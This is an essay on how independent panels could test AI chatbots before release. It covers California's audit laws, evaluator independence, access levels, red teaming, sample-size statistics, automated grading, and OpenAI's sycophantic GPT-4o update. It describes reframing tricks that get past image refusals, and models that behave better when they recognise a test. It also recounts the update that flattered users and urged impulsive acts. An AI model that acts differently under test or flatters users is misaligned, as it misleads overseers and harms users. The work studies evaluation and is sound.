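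A later version would have created a seven-member state commission to set standards, with guaranteed seats for civil society and workers, but the legislature removed that too. The agency must now convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It has to consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations only "as appropriate", so civil society and workers no longer have guaranteed seats.

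AB 1405 is stricter. The agency must open the register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has several rules on conflicts of interest:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or other relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself.
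- It may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the company in the matter under audit.
- Individual auditors may not look for a job with the company, or accept one, while they are working on the audit.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor can approve a company's controls and apply to work there days later. Auditors who hope to do this have a reason to be lenient during the audit.

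The auditor's report must cover the scope, the results, possible remedies for each deficiency, and any gaps in the evidence or access. The last requirement stops auditors from leaving out what they could not examine. But the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Members of the public can report misconduct by auditors, and the agency can remove an offender from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of some of these requirements.

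Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This makes them more useful than the federal bills for addressing social harms, but more so for some harms than others. An audit could cover discrimination and privacy because California has its own laws on both. It is less likely to cover copyright, which is mainly a matter of federal law, or misinformation, much of which is legal. A verification organisation may look at wider risks, but the law does not specify which ones. An early version's list of "high-impact" risks resembled the federal list and included cyberattacks, weapons, malign persuasion and models acting autonomously.

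### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) for moving evaluators into the company developing the model. Outsiders have often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the incident involving Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Other failures depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

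Apollo has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the idea. Its argument concerns loss of control rather than social harms, but parts of it apply to both. An evaluator who is present before training starts could ask which novels and personal records are in the data while the developer can still remove them. Early access helps less with biased references, since outsiders can find those by testing the finished tool.

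Embedding panel members in the company could weaken their independence, because someone who eats lunch with the developers every day may come to see a delayed launch as the developers do. It would also suit the panel's technical members better than the rest, since a working nurse or translator is unlikely to move into an AI company for six months.

Support for independent evaluation grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. Khari Johnson of CalMatters reported in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a September letter on embedded evaluation that favoured standards for independent evaluators. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. According to Finland's foreign ministry, nearly 30 countries backed a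 joint statement calling for independent evaluations. Many agree on the principle, but a government can support independent evaluation without deciding who should pay for it.

California may have to decide sooner, because Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether the state should require embedded evaluators at companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate AI audit. Requiring embedded evaluators would change the last row of the table most, because a company could no longer refuse to let them in. The state would still have to settle their pay and their right to publish.

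### "We want them to let us back in"

Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both California laws, told CalMatters that evaluators feel they must watch their words, "because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they were leaving out to keep their access and contracts. Her remark, which Lost Coast Outpost carried, is second-hand and does not name the evaluators. But it describes a problem that rules against bribes and shareholdings do not address. Even if a developer never threatens them, evaluators can see that a harsh report might lose them access or contracts.

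Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the federal accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could honour the accord with a thorough audit, and another with a narrow audit by a firm that had helped to design the controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain customers from stricter standards. Her objection is still sound, and she is open about her firm's interest.

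She proposes that assessors disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. Disclosure is easy and worthwhile, but readers who know only that an assessor has a conflict still have to guess how much it affected the assessment.

Desai also favours accreditation, in which an outside body checks an evaluator's competence and impartiality. This would help keep out firms that know nothing about AI, but it could also make panels less mixed, because a tenants' group is unlikely to hold a certificate in AI assurance. AB 1405 deals with this sensibly by requiring an audit team to have the necessary skills collectively. A panel could follow the same rule, with accredited testers working alongside people who know about housing.

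Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and too scarce. An evaluator would then not need to please a particular client to get paid. The plan would have the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, start the fund. This is convenient because the industry has the money, but the industry as a whole could still prefer lenient evaluators. A public body or an independent board would be a better choice to assign the work.

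If the body in charge picked evaluators at random from a qualified list, developers could not choose their own, and a reputation for leniency would no longer attract business. This works best with a long list. If only three organisations can test a model for memorised text, each will expect to evaluate the same developers repeatedly. The draw also has to account for expertise, so that a specialist in image copyright is not assigned to test a medical chatbot in Kiswahili.

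Pooled funding, certification and random selection don't guarantee an evaluator access, because the developer still has to grant it. Anthropic's proposal for legislation would partly solve this, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would have to engage an independent evaluator regularly, show it an unredacted risk report and answer reasonable questions. The evaluator would publish a review and could criticise the developer freely, as long as it kept confidential information secret. But the developer would apparently still choose the evaluator, and the duty would cover only the listed catastrophic risks.

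### A workable panel

The state commission that California dropped is a useful starting point. It would have had seven members serving four-year terms: one from a larger AI business, one from a smaller one, an academic, a civil society representative, a worker representative, the head of the state accountancy board and the attorney general. That group is reasonable for setting standards, but a panel that tests tools needs more people who can find faults. Industry members should probably advise the panel without voting, since they would be judging their employer's tools or a rival's.

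One version would have nine voting members. Seven would be permanent:

- a chair with experience of auditing
- two technical testers
- an employment or housing lawyer, for discrimination
- a writer, artist or copyright lawyer
- a privacy specialist
- a fact-checker or public health communicator, for misinformation

The other two members would join for a single tool. For the writing assistant with the biased references, they might be a recruiter and someone from an organisation of migrant workers. For a medical chatbot, they might be a nurse and a patient.

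A public body would appoint the permanent members from open nominations, for three years, with two or three places falling vacant each year. Members could serve only one term, so they would not need to please anyone to be reappointed. Developers could object to a member over a specific conflict of interest but could not propose a replacement. All developers above a certain size would pay into a fund, and members would receive the same daily rate whatever they found.

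The recusal rules could borrow from AB 1405. A member would sit out a test if they had worked for the developer or a direct competitor in the previous 12 months, owned shares in the developer, or helped to build the tool. Members could not take a job with a developer for a year after testing its tool, which would restore the rule that California's legislators dropped.

Affected people also have interests in the result. Nearly every published novelist has a stake because their books may be in the training data, and excluding them all would defeat the purpose of the seat. Members could share their group's general concerns, but anyone who stands to gain personally from a particular verdict, such as a novelist who is suing the developer, should step aside.

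The panel would publish its report under its own name, including any dissent and a list of any access it requested but did not receive. The developer would get two weeks to point out errors and trade secrets but could not edit the findings. Only the appointing body could dismiss a member. It would need a listed reason, such as misconduct or an undeclared conflict of interest, and would have to state that reason publicly.

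This would cost more than asking a few experts to test a chatbot for a week, and small developers might need a cheaper version. It would also shift some of the risk of interference from companies to politicians, since a government that disliked the panel's work on discrimination could fill vacancies with people who had no interest in the subject. Fixed seats for each harm would make that harder, but not impossible. Unless the law required developers to submit their tools, a developer that disliked its first report could refuse to submit another tool.

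## How a panel would test a tool before release

Suppose a developer is eight weeks from releasing a general chatbot that also makes pictures. It submits the chatbot to a nine-person panel made up of seven permanent members and, for this tool, a teacher and a newspaper picture editor. Even an independent panel will learn little from poor tests. The members have to choose which harms to test for, define what counts as a failure, get access to the tool, attack it, and turn what they find into tests they can repeat thousands of times. Then they grade the results, let the developer make repairs, test again, write a report and advise on release.

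### Deciding what counts as a failure

A chatbot can go wrong in more ways than nine people could check in eight weeks. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI chooses which risks to test. Before testing, the company asks what the risk is, who might suffer and who or what would cause it. For GPT-4, it gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and models that act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it gave more weight to misinformation and bias.

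OpenAI's staff usually first choose which harms to test, because they know the model best, and outside testers then refine or widen the list. With a panel, the developer's staff should explain what the chatbot can do, but the panel should choose the harms, so that the developer cannot leave copyright off the list.

This panel picks one question for each social harm. It asks whether the chatbot writes weaker references for people with foreign-sounding names, reproduces protected characters, reveals private addresses or makes fake news photographs. The picture editor worries most about fake photographs of trouble at polling stations, which might keep people from voting.

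Because "fake news photograph" is too vague to test, the panel decides that the chatbot fails if it makes a picture that an ordinary viewer could take for a news photograph of an invented event at a real polling station. A cartoon of a burning ballot box passes, but a realistic picture fails even if it has a small "made by AI" label in the corner, since anyone can crop the label out.

The panel also sets the number of trials and the highest acceptable failure rate before it sees any results. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends registering such decisions in advance so that nobody can reinterpret the test. Otherwise a developer whose tool failed 12 times could say that the pictures were obviously satire, and a panel that disliked the developer could broaden the definition of failure until it found some.

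Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. The polling-station test measures whether the chatbot makes certain pictures, not whether voters would believe them or stay at home.

### What each level of access reveals

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it. They had dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks in mind, but their scheme also helps with social harms.

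| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | What they can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read answers and written reasoning; switch filters on and off; try versions without safety training | Standing instructions, topics left out of the training data, safeguards | Obvious faults |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on their own data; see the probability of each word | Settings and the methods behind the developer's own tests | Hidden abilities, weak safeguards, more exact failure rates |
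| AL3, "white-box" | Examine and change the model's internal calculations | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports | Behaviour that requests alone may never bring out |

Seeing word probabilities can save testers at AL2 a lot of work. A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one. If it would complete a private address only once in 10,000 answers, a tester at AL1 might never see it happen, but a tester at AL2 could read the low probability directly.

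AL3 helps a panel assess models that behave better when they recognise a test, which is why Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access.

The access the panel needs depends on the harm it is testing for. To test for fake photographs, it mainly needs the finished chatbot, though turning off the filters would show whether they are the only protection. For copyright and privacy, controlled searches of the training data are most useful, and Charnock and colleagues count these among the most extensive disclosures. They accept that a developer may grant more access in one respect than in another, so the panel could reasonably ask for ordinary use of the chatbot plus searches of its training data.

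Testers also need time. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is close to the 30-day federal window in the United States. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or rerun ones that went wrong.

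### The security objection

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving a panel access. Testers could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards. A model's word probabilities can help an outsider work out its size and structure. Someone who tests for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. A malicious tester could use a version without safety training to plan a cyberattack.

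Charnock and colleagues answer with precautions that are common in other industries. The model can stay on the developer's computers while testers work through a connection that hides its weights. Accounts can expire automatically, logs can record who opened which file, and testers can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 this way. Their answer is persuasive for social harms, since a picture editor doesn't need the weights or advice on pathogens. But these precautions take up the developer's staff time, which is scarce just before a launch.

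The panel also has to keep its test requests secret from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* treats the two kinds of secrecy as one problem.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind piloted a way to test a model without revealing the model to the evaluator or the test questions to the developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot, which used cryptographically secure computing environments. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that DeepMind's partner was AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, which took no payment. They used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the operator should be unable to read.

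A panel may not yet be able to use enclaves routinely. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved must be online at the same time and that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently.

Some developers have since widened access by bringing evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. In November OpenAI said that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Readers therefore can't tell how much access "embedded" evaluators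 have until the developer lists what they can open.

### Attacking the chatbot

Once the panel has access, it spends two weeks trying to make the chatbot fail. Some members get loose instructions and look for unknown faults, while others test for a particular harm. Ahmad and colleagues explain that the interface also affects the testing. The ordinary chat screen shows testers what users will see, a programming connection lets them send many requests quickly, and a testing screen can display several answers side by side. Testers record each request and answer, the type of harm, how serious it is and why they think so.

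Suppose the picture editor asks for a photograph of ballot boxes burning outside a named town hall, and the chatbot refuses. She then asks for a still from a documentary about the same fire, and it produces a convincing picture. The panel now knows the fault exists and knows one way to trigger it.

OpenAI's outside testers have made similar discoveries. People testing its DALL-E image generator found "visual synonyms", descriptions that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and the company strengthened those defences before release. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used recordings of this to build safeguards and a test for the fault. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists the testers by name, so readers can look up their backgrounds. But OpenAI chose these examples, so they don't show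 how often outsiders find something its staff would have missed.

Ahmad and colleagues warn that testers may suffer psychologically from harmful material, especially if they belong to marginalised groups. Early access can also give testers an advantage over rivals in research or business. A panel should offer its members counselling and have them agree not to exploit what they learn.

### Thousands of testers at DEF CON

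The largest public attempt took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Participants chose from a board of challenges and tried to get past the models' safeguards. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) says the challenges covered information integrity, privacy and societal harm. These subjects are much closer to the four social harms than those of most government testing.

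Each session lasted fifty minutes. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* follows Carlos Moreno, who wanted to see how students in his home state of Oklahoma might use chatbots amid disputes over the teaching of history. A test written in California might not have covered this.

Participants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging, about one for every 60 messages. According to ITPro Today, the judges accepted 76% of the submissions that claimed to show faulty mathematics, 61% of those on geographic misinformation and 45% of those on legal misinformation. Participants found it much harder to make the chatbots break their own rules.

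People submitted only the attempts they thought had worked, so a 45% success rate does not mean that the chatbots got 45% of legal questions wrong. The event did show that members of the public can find many faults quickly.

The following year's event was less of a spectacle. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that participants used Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK's AI institute, to examine a single model and practise reporting its flaws. This is closer to what a panel needs, because a developer can do more with a documented flaw than with one strange answer.

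Singapore's government ran a red-teaming challenge in late 2024, in which people from several Asian countries tested AI models for cultural bias in English and regional languages. A panel could use this design if the chatbot will be sold in several countries.

### Turning a discovery into a repeatable test

The developer could quickly block the word "documentary" without fixing the fault that the documentary trick exposes. The panel therefore needs a test that also covers other requests that expose the same fault.

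OpenAI's work on DALL-E 3 shows how to turn testers' findings into a repeatable test. Outside testers had found gaps in how the system handled sexual content, self-harm and pictures that could spread misinformation. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more requests like the ones they had used. An automated classifier then checked whether the system refused each bad request or rewrote it safely before any picture appeared. The company could easily rerun this test on later versions.

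For the chatbot, the panel writes 120 framings, such as a documentary still, a film set or a training exercise for police. It combines each framing with 25 places and events to make 3,000 requests. It adds harmless requests, such as a drawing of people queuing to vote, so that, as in China's assessment, a tool cannot pass by refusing everything.

### How many trials are enough?

The 3,000 attack requests show how well the chatbot resists one kind of trick. To find out how often ordinary users would get a fake news photograph, the panel also draws a random sample of the election-picture requests that users made to the developer's previous image tool, after the developer has removed personal details.

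Suppose the chatbot fails once in every 1,000 such requests. Each request then has a 0.999 chance of passing, and the chance that 300 in a row all pass is 0.999^300, or about 74%. A panel that stopped after 300 trials would therefore probably miss the fault.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the panel needs enough trials, n, to make 0.999^n no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

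Kaur reaches the same figure and applies the calculation to AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests. A model that failed once in 1,000 times would have a 59% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure. The panel needs 299 trials for a fault that occurs once in 100 times and about 30,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000.

The panel can also turn the sum round. If it sees no failures in n trials, what is the highest failure rate that remains plausible? It looks for the rate p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

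(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 1% after 300 tests without a failure, and below about 0.1% after 3,000. Even 0.1% may be too high. If people request two million election pictures during a campaign, that rate would produce 2,000 fakes.

### Why red teaming does not fit the formula

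The arithmetic assumes that the panel draws requests at random from those users will make, and that one result does not influence another. Red teamers instead choose requests that seem likely to make the tool fail, and they adjust each one based on the last answer. If 40 of the picture editor's 100 attempts succeed, that does not mean the public will get fakes 40% of the time. If none succeeds, she cannot divide three by 100 and claim a failure rate below 3%.

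Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, however many requests it contains. A second trial would start again with another tester who had not seen the first tester's work.

One campaign can still be strong evidence if the testers are good. Suppose they would break a faulty tool nine times in ten and an acceptable one only once in ten. If they fail to break the chatbot, the odds that it is faulty fall by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, where a tool fails either once in 1,000 times or half as often, the panel would need about 4,400 fixed requests to get as much evidence. It is hard to know how good the testers are, but the panel could give them an older version with a known fault, without telling them, and see whether they find it.

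Kaur compared two well-known fixed sets of test requests with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users and found that the test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. A perfect score on such a set is therefore weak evidence of how a tool will perform in everyday use.

The panel's 3,000 attack requests are not independent either, because a chatbot that falls for one documentary request will probably fall for the next. A standard correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per framing and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 requests per framing and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 requests are equivalent to roughly 880 independent ones. A run with no failures then puts the failure rate below about one in 300 rather than one in 1,000. This correction is only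 approximate, but it is better than treating the requests as independent.

Testers also have to say what they are counting. Anthropic reported that four of 328 requests to Claude 2, an early model, had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that Anthropic had collected five responses to each request, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those were harmful. Users would want to know the rate of harmful responses, since responses are what they receive.

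### Getting people to agree on the grades

Graders have to decide which pictures fail. If two graders often disagree, the failure rate depends on which of them did the grading.

Simple percentages can hide this. Suppose two people grade the same 100 pictures, each fails ten, and they agree on only five of those ten. They have given the same grade to 90 of the 100 pictures, which sounds excellent, although they agree on just half of each other's failures. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

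α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Here the graders disagree on 10% of pictures, and chance alone would produce about 18% disagreement, so alpha is about 0.45. An alpha of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

The panel should use a practice set to check whether its graders apply the definition the same way. If they disagree about black-and-white pictures, for example, the panel can clarify the definition and try again. Once the real test begins, the definition has to stay fixed.

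### Handing the grading to a machine

Testing for several harms, with thousands of requests for each and a retest after every repair, can produce more answers than people could grade in eight weeks. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a way to pass experts' criteria to an automated grader. They developed it at Forum AI and tried it on AI answers about the news.

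The method starts with interviews in which senior professionals, such as former intelligence directors and journalists, judge real AI answers and explain their reasoning. Staff turn the explanations into written standards, which other experts use independently to label a set of answers. Where they disagree, a senior expert decides, or a larger group does if the disagreement is fundamental. Engineers then adjust an AI grader until it reproduces the experts' labels, and test it on answers they didn't use for the adjustment.

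Goldfarb and colleagues set two minimum scores. Agreement among the experts had to reach an alpha of 0.67. The grader had to score above 0.70 on F1, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the experts' labels that it finds.

| Task | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Grader against experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
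| Political neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The experts' agreement on political lean fell just short of the target. The grader's score of 0.79 on that task is less reassuring than it looks, because the grader had learned to match labels on which the experts often differed.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to write their own standards for judging sources, without showing them the experts' labels. In spotting bad sources, the expert-guided grader scored 0.79 on kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, while the two agents scored 0.30 and 0.03. This is good evidence that a capable model does not arrive at the experts' criteria by itself, but weaker evidence that the criteria are right, because the guided grader had practised on labels of the same kind and was scored against the experts' opinions. Even the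 guided grader's ratings of the sourcing in whole answers correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.37).

The panel could use this method for fake photographs, but it would have to write new standards and test them on pictures. Goldfarb and colleagues tested theirs only on text and had not yet validated a grader for factual accuracy, the part most relevant to misinformation.

A grader's mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. If 3,000 pictures include three real failures and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 30 false alarms, which two people can sort out in an hour. Missed failures are a bigger problem. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the panel needs about 3,740 trials instead of 2,995 for the same 95% chance of seeing one. The panel can estimate how many failures the grader misses by adding known examples of failures to the pictures it checks.

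### Repairs and retests

The panel describes the documentary fault to the developer and hands over some of the requests, but keeps the others for the retest. The retest will show whether the developer has fixed the fault or only blocked the examples, because a chatbot with the fault fixed should also withstand framings the developer has never seen.

Testers may need more trials to show that a repair helped than they needed to find the fault. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 independent requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The panel should also rerun its other tests, because a new filter might stop the chatbot from drawing any polling station or make it refuse requests about some communities more than others.

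The panel needs to test the version the public will get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective. The institute had great expertise and early access, but the public still had to rely on the company's claims about the finished product. The panel should therefore reserve its last week for the final version, and the developer should not change that version afterwards without asking for another test.

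### The report and the advice

A useful report lets readers check each claim against the test behind it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested and whether the two match. "The chatbot does not make fake news photographs" would fail this check. The panel could instead write that it sent 3,000 randomly chosen election-picture requests to the final version and found no failures, so the failure rate for such requests is probably below one in 1,000. It would report the results of the attack requests separately, and state the graders' alpha, the access it received and the harms it had no time to test.

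Developers rarely report both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Kaur found only one result reported this way in nine public documents from leading developers.

The developer may object to parts of the report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. Anthropic says that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are legitimate, but neither justifies hiding a failure rate. The panel can publish how often the documentary trick worked and withhold its exact wording until the developer has fixed the weakness.

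Finally, the panel advises the developer to release the chatbot, delay it, or release it with limits, for instance without pictures of real polling stations. The decision depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on the test results. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the tool is as likely to be unsafe as safe. To conclude that the tool fails once in 2,000 times rather than once in 1,000, this regulator would need about 9,200 trials without a failure, three times as many as the panel ran.

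The figure of 100 is a matter of judgment. A developer losing money every week might choose five, and an election official might choose 1,000. The panel should state the figure it used so that readers who would choose a different one can see whether the advice would change.

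## Whether testing before release prevents harm

The panel in the polling-station example can advise the developer to wait, but its advice prevents harm only if serious harms show up before release, the panel finds them, the developer acts on the findings, and the harm avoided outweighs what is lost by delaying.

All four premises have to hold, so one weak premise can undermine the argument. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 60% of the harm a tool would do comes from faults that are visible before release, the panel finds 70% of those, and the developer repairs half of what the panel reports. Testing then prevents 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%, of the harm. If the untested tool would do $50 million of damage, testing saves $10.5 million, which justifies a month's delay costing $8 million. If the developer repairs only a fifth of the reported faults, the saving falls to $4.2 million and the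 delay is no longer worth it. A panel's power to get faults repaired can therefore matter as much as its skill at finding them.

### What 76 experts expected

Specialists tend to be optimistic about outside testing. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists to rate 27 ways of reducing four kinds of risk. These were bias and discrimination, damage to democratic processes (which overlaps with misinformation), disruption of critical sectors, and threats to public health and safety, including weapons. The list did not include copyright or privacy.

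Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% of the experts agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. Almost two-thirds put such audits among their ten preferred measures. Agreement was slightly higher for reporting of safety incidents, at 70% to 91%.

A survey like this can show what informed people expect, but not that audits reduce harm, because it didn't measure harm. Uuk and colleagues also told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Those assumptions settle much of what is in dispute, since a developer overseen by a competent regulator would find it hard to ignore an audit.

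The people who answered may not be typical either. Uuk and colleagues approached 303 experts, and a quarter replied. People from industry, who are the most likely to know how audits affect launch schedules, made up 17% of those approached but only 8% of those who answered, or about six people. Some respondents also pointed to the lack of standard testing methods and warned that audits alone may not deal with complex or long-term risks.

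### Harms that appear too early or too late

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluation group METR in January 2025, argues that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly even during training. A panel that starts work eight weeks before launch is too late to prevent any of these. METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, to secure and monitor it better, and to tell the public more about models they haven't released.

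METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms and is probably necessary. Its argument is weaker for most social harms than for cyberattacks. A writing assistant that marks down foreign-sounding names does little damage while only the developer's engineers are using it, unless the company also uses it to screen job applicants. The main exception is the copying of books and personal details, which happens during training.

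Mass use is the bigger difficulty for social harms. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one conversation a week, a fault that appeared once in a million conversations would affect 500 people every week. A panel running a few thousand trials would almost certainly miss it. People also find new uses for a tool. OpenAI noticed many people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Even careful testers in 2024 might not have thought to test for that.

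Some developers conclude that the public has to do part of the testing. In February 2023 Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president at Microsoft, said that companies could not perfect a product in a lab and had to let people try it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes him and disagrees, arguing that products should stay in the lab until developers have fully tested them and made them safe. Mehdi is right that nobody can test for everything, but a panel can still be useful if some serious faults are visible before release, and the two best-documented failures of recent years suggest that they sometimes are.

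### Models that recognise a test

A panel can still miss a fault. One reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would with ordinary users. It may recognise the test because the scenario seems artificial or because a request resembles a published test.

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, and some tests are easier to recognize than others. A single request for a job reference looks ordinary whatever the applicant's name, but a thousand nearly identical requests in a row look like a test for discrimination, so the panel should vary the wording and mix them with everyday tasks. Requests for fake photographs of burning ballot boxes are harder to disguise, so the panel could compare the model's answers in the test with its answers to similar requests from real users after release. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the original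 result.

Testers find less when they are rushed. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, typically with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, according to its paper *Addressing Recent Incidents*. That leaves little time for an employment lawyer to investigate why a model writes slightly less warm job references for one group.

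### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update even though some testers had noticed that something was wrong. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision.

The update changed GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly by scoring their answers, and for this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. People often like being agreed with, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn to agree with them.

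OpenAI tested the changes to its model separately, and each looked beneficial. Together they may have produced a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It might, for instance, have encouraged someone to go through with a plan to stop taking their medication.

OpenAI checked the update in several ways. Automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's own experts also talked to the model, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none named flattery as the problem. The company had no launch test for flattery, although its researchers were already studying related subjects such as emotional reliance.

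The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for deception and for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, but it used them more to track overall progress than to block a release. The same gap between measuring a problem and blocking a release would affect a test for misinformation.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease, and it went with the numbers. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

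OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised several changes:

- Faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality can now block a launch, even if nobody can measure them exactly and user trials look good.
- Tests for flattery become part of the launch process.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
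- OpenAI announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

The episode shows that a warning may achieve little when the person giving it cannot delay the release. The testers were OpenAI employees, so it doesn't show what an outside panel would have found. An outside panel with the same vague suspicion would have faced the same favourable user ratings. It could have published its concern, which employees usually cannot do, but a report that the model seemed "slightly off" would probably have attracted little attention.

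The power to delay the release for a week would have been enough here. Nine people should not be able to stop a product indefinitely because of a feeling, so the panel would have to turn its suspicion into a test within that week. To test for flattery, it could ask the model to judge the same business plan twice, once as a user who loves it and once as a user who thinks it is terrible, and count how often the model agrees with both. If the panel found nothing by the end of the week, the release would go ahead.

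OpenAI's new rules give its own staff a similar power. But the company made the rules and could change them before a launch if they proved inconvenient.

### The images made with Grok

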